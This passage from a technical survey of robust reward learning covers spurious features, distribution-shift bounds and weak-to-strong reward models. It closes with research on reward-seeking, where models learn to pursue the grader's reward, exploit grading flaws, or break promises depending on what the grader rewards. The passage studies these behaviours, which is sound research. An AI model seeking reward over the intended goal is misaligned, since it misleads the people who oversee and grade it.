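In a further test, the researchers planted an unstable feature by adding a stock opening phrase to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94 percent of the time. At test time, they added the phrase to 30 percent of both kinds of answer, which made it uninformative. The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it would lose about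 9 points, so the ordinary model evidently relied on the phrase heavily.

It is less clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase. The phrase predicted preference in the training data, and nothing in the training objective distinguishes a clue that people care about from one that merely accompanies their choices. Removing all information about preference from the unused set could just as well move the phrase into the set that determines the reward. The result is evidence that the method worked on this clue, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on others.

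CausalRM also made the reward almost independent of length. When mathematical answers were grouped by length, the groups' average rewards had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN, a method designed to remove length bias. The other general-purpose reward models tested gave lower scores to longer solutions, the reverse of the usual preference for long answers in dialogue. But Yang and colleagues measured this only on preferred solutions, which were all correct, so the reward should not have varied with length. The result doesn't show whether CausalRM can use length where it is informative. The method has no step that divides a feature such as length into useful and useless parts.

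### Reasons attached to preferences

People's explanations of their preferences provide information that their choices alone do not. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use these explanations to train reward models for simulated robots. In one set of tasks, a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in some training tasks and always blue in others, and the colours are swapped at test time.

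Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each robot movement as a vector $\phi$ and converts the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction $\psi$. It then splits the vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}.$$

Both parts contribute to the reward, but the first part, the reason, must explain the preference. The strict version of the method pushes the second part's contribution to be equal for the two movements in a pair. The looser version only encourages the second part's contribution to differ less between the two movements than the first part's does.

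With two training tasks, accuracy at judging which cube the robot should pick up after the colour swap was 60 percent for ordinary training on both tasks, 63 percent for the looser version of the method and 82 percent for the strict one. Accuracy with the original colours did not fall. The method depends partly on varied training data. If every larger cube had been red, it could have learned to place colour along the direction for "larger". Using the same direction for tasks with opposite colours rules this out. Invariance methods apply the same principle to environments.

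The strict version can lower accuracy when people have several reasons. In a second set of tasks, where the reasons varied from pair to pair, accuracy at judging how well a robot pushed an object past a wall fell from 89.3 percent to 84.3 with the strict version and 82.3 with the looser one. But on a task absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 54.7 percent to 66.3 with the strict version and 62.7 with the looser one.

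ReCouPLe comes closest to separating the parts of an unstable feature, because the reason attached to a pair identifies what matters. If the method were applied to length, a reason such as "it explains every step" could lead it to give credit for detail but not for padding. The strict version would discard any useful information the reason left out, while the looser version could keep some of it. This extension to language is an inference, and the robot experiments used computer-generated reasons that were always accurate. Not every pair needs a reason, though, since the strict version still reached 78 percent on the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of the pairs had one.

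Across the three methods, ordinary accuracy fell less often than the theoretical tradeoff between invariance and accuracy would suggest. This doesn't refute the theory, because these reward models learned from limited data, where a constraint can also prevent overfitting. Crome and ReCouPLe also used information that ordinary training did not.

### Bounds for language models

A different approach is to assume that the model's representation of a text misses part of the shift, and to limit the harm that part can do. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) considers variables that the representation leaves out, such as who wrote the text. The standard correction for a shift gives more weight to training texts that resemble the new ones, but it can adjust only for differences that the representation captures.

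The error of this correction depends on two omissions. One is the part of the outcome that the omitted variables would help to predict, and the other is the part of the shift that they would help to describe. Neither does harm alone, because the error is the average product of the two. It can therefore be no larger than their correlation times their typical sizes:

$$\lvert\text{error}\rvert \le \rho\, C_Y C_D\, \sigma\nu.$$

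The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the outcome, and $\nu$, the typical size of the weights. The analyst must assume the strength of the omitted variables, $\rho\, C_Y C_D$, where $C_Y$ and $C_D$ express the two omissions relative to $\sigma$ and $\nu$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the omissions. Training can then minimize the worst-case loss, which is the estimated loss plus the bound. Setting the strength to zero gives the standard correction, and increasing it gives more protection.

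Lin and colleagues tried 11 assumed strengths on each of two real datasets. One task was to predict how positive sentences with negative intent seem to readers, after training on sentences with positive intent. The other was to detect hate speech on the site Gab after training on Reddit. In both, performance first improved as the assumed strength rose, then declined. The best strength was about 0.8 for the first task and 0.06 for the second, so a value that suits one dataset can be far too cautious for another. The researchers found these peaks using test labels, and they suggest that analysts without such labels estimate a plausible strength by comparing a simple text representation with a richer one.

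The trained models in these tests were linear and used a small set of text features. Lin and colleagues also applied the bound to a large language model, GPT-4.1, but only to evaluate it. The standard correction overestimated its performance on altered mathematics problems, especially when the alterations changed the logic of the solution. The worst-case bound reached the true performance at some assumed strength, but this only weakly supports the method because a large enough assumed strength will cover any shortfall.

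Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead limit how far the reward model can move. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from the labels of a smaller, less capable one. The large model may do well on the dataset that supplied the labels but poorly on others. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal representation of each answer and its representation before this training. The penalty resembles the one Londschien and colleagues put on departures from an external hospital model, and it relies on the earlier representation transferring better. ANCHOR doesn't limit how far a policy can later move when optimizing the reward.

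The researchers used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They trained on one dataset and tested on the other two of the same kind. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer3. Each figure is how many points more accurate the model was than its weak teacher.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (training source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
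|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Blending trained and original weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every limit on movement improved results on the new datasets, although blending the weights and training fewer parameters slightly reduced the gain on HelpSteer3. Across all datasets and two model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Of the three penalty strengths the researchers compared on HelpSteer3, the weakest gave the best results on both old and new data. Having no penalty was worse than having the weakest one, so the best strength lies between a tight constraint and none, and may be below the range they tried.

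Staying close to the earlier representation doesn't guarantee transfer. With ANCHOR, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its weak teacher on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 0.04 points below without it. Le and colleagues found that the failure persisted at other penalty strengths and suggest that the two datasets reflect partly different preferences. If so, the mechanism that generates the target has changed, and no limit on the representation can fix that.

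### Goals that are stable for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that behaves well in the training environments but has a different goal from the intended one. In an early example, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, a video game agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Training levels with coins in different places would separate these two goals.

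More varied training doesn't remove every unintended goal, however. Almost every training environment has a grader, the program or model that assigns the reward, so trying to work out what the grader rewards can succeed in almost all of them. If training consists of 10,000 episodes spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps in only one kind can earn rewards in at most 100 episodes, while this strategy can earn them in all 10,000.

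A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test hypotheses like the one in *Physics of RL*.

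In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set describes a grader that rewards a particular coding style and another authority, such as the user, that prefers the opposite style. The second set reverses the two preferences. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first copy uses it in 70 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both sets are needed because training on only one might increase use of the style simply by making it more familiar.

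The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in an early one.

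To check the measure, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The model's grader gap on one coding style was 33 points before that training and 86 after. The gap may not grow in every model, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

These results bear on whether good behaviour in many environments shows that a model has the intended goal. The argument that it does not has four steps, with different kinds of support:

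- A model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues reward behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. This follows from the definitions.
- Reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues measured this in one training run, and the Olmo 3 experiment did not find it.
- Varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is a hypothesis from a toy model. The o3 versions differed in how much training they had received, so their growing gap doesn't isolate the effect of variety.
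- A reward-seeking model may behave badly where nobody grades it, or where the grader makes mistakes. This is an inference, although the promise-keeping test supports part of it.

Stability across training environments can't identify which goal a model has learned. Doing the task well and getting a high grade are both stable goals when the graders are accurate, and adding more environments with accurate graders would not tell them apart. A situation without a grader is like a direction of shift that no training environment contained.

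Ruling out the intended goal would not show which goal the model has instead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. Telling these motives apart requires situations in which they lead to different behaviour. The invented documents create such situations for motives tied to the grader and motives tied to other authorities. Correcting bad behaviour with more graded training is less informative. As Højmark and colleagues point out, it may change only what the model believes the grader rewards.
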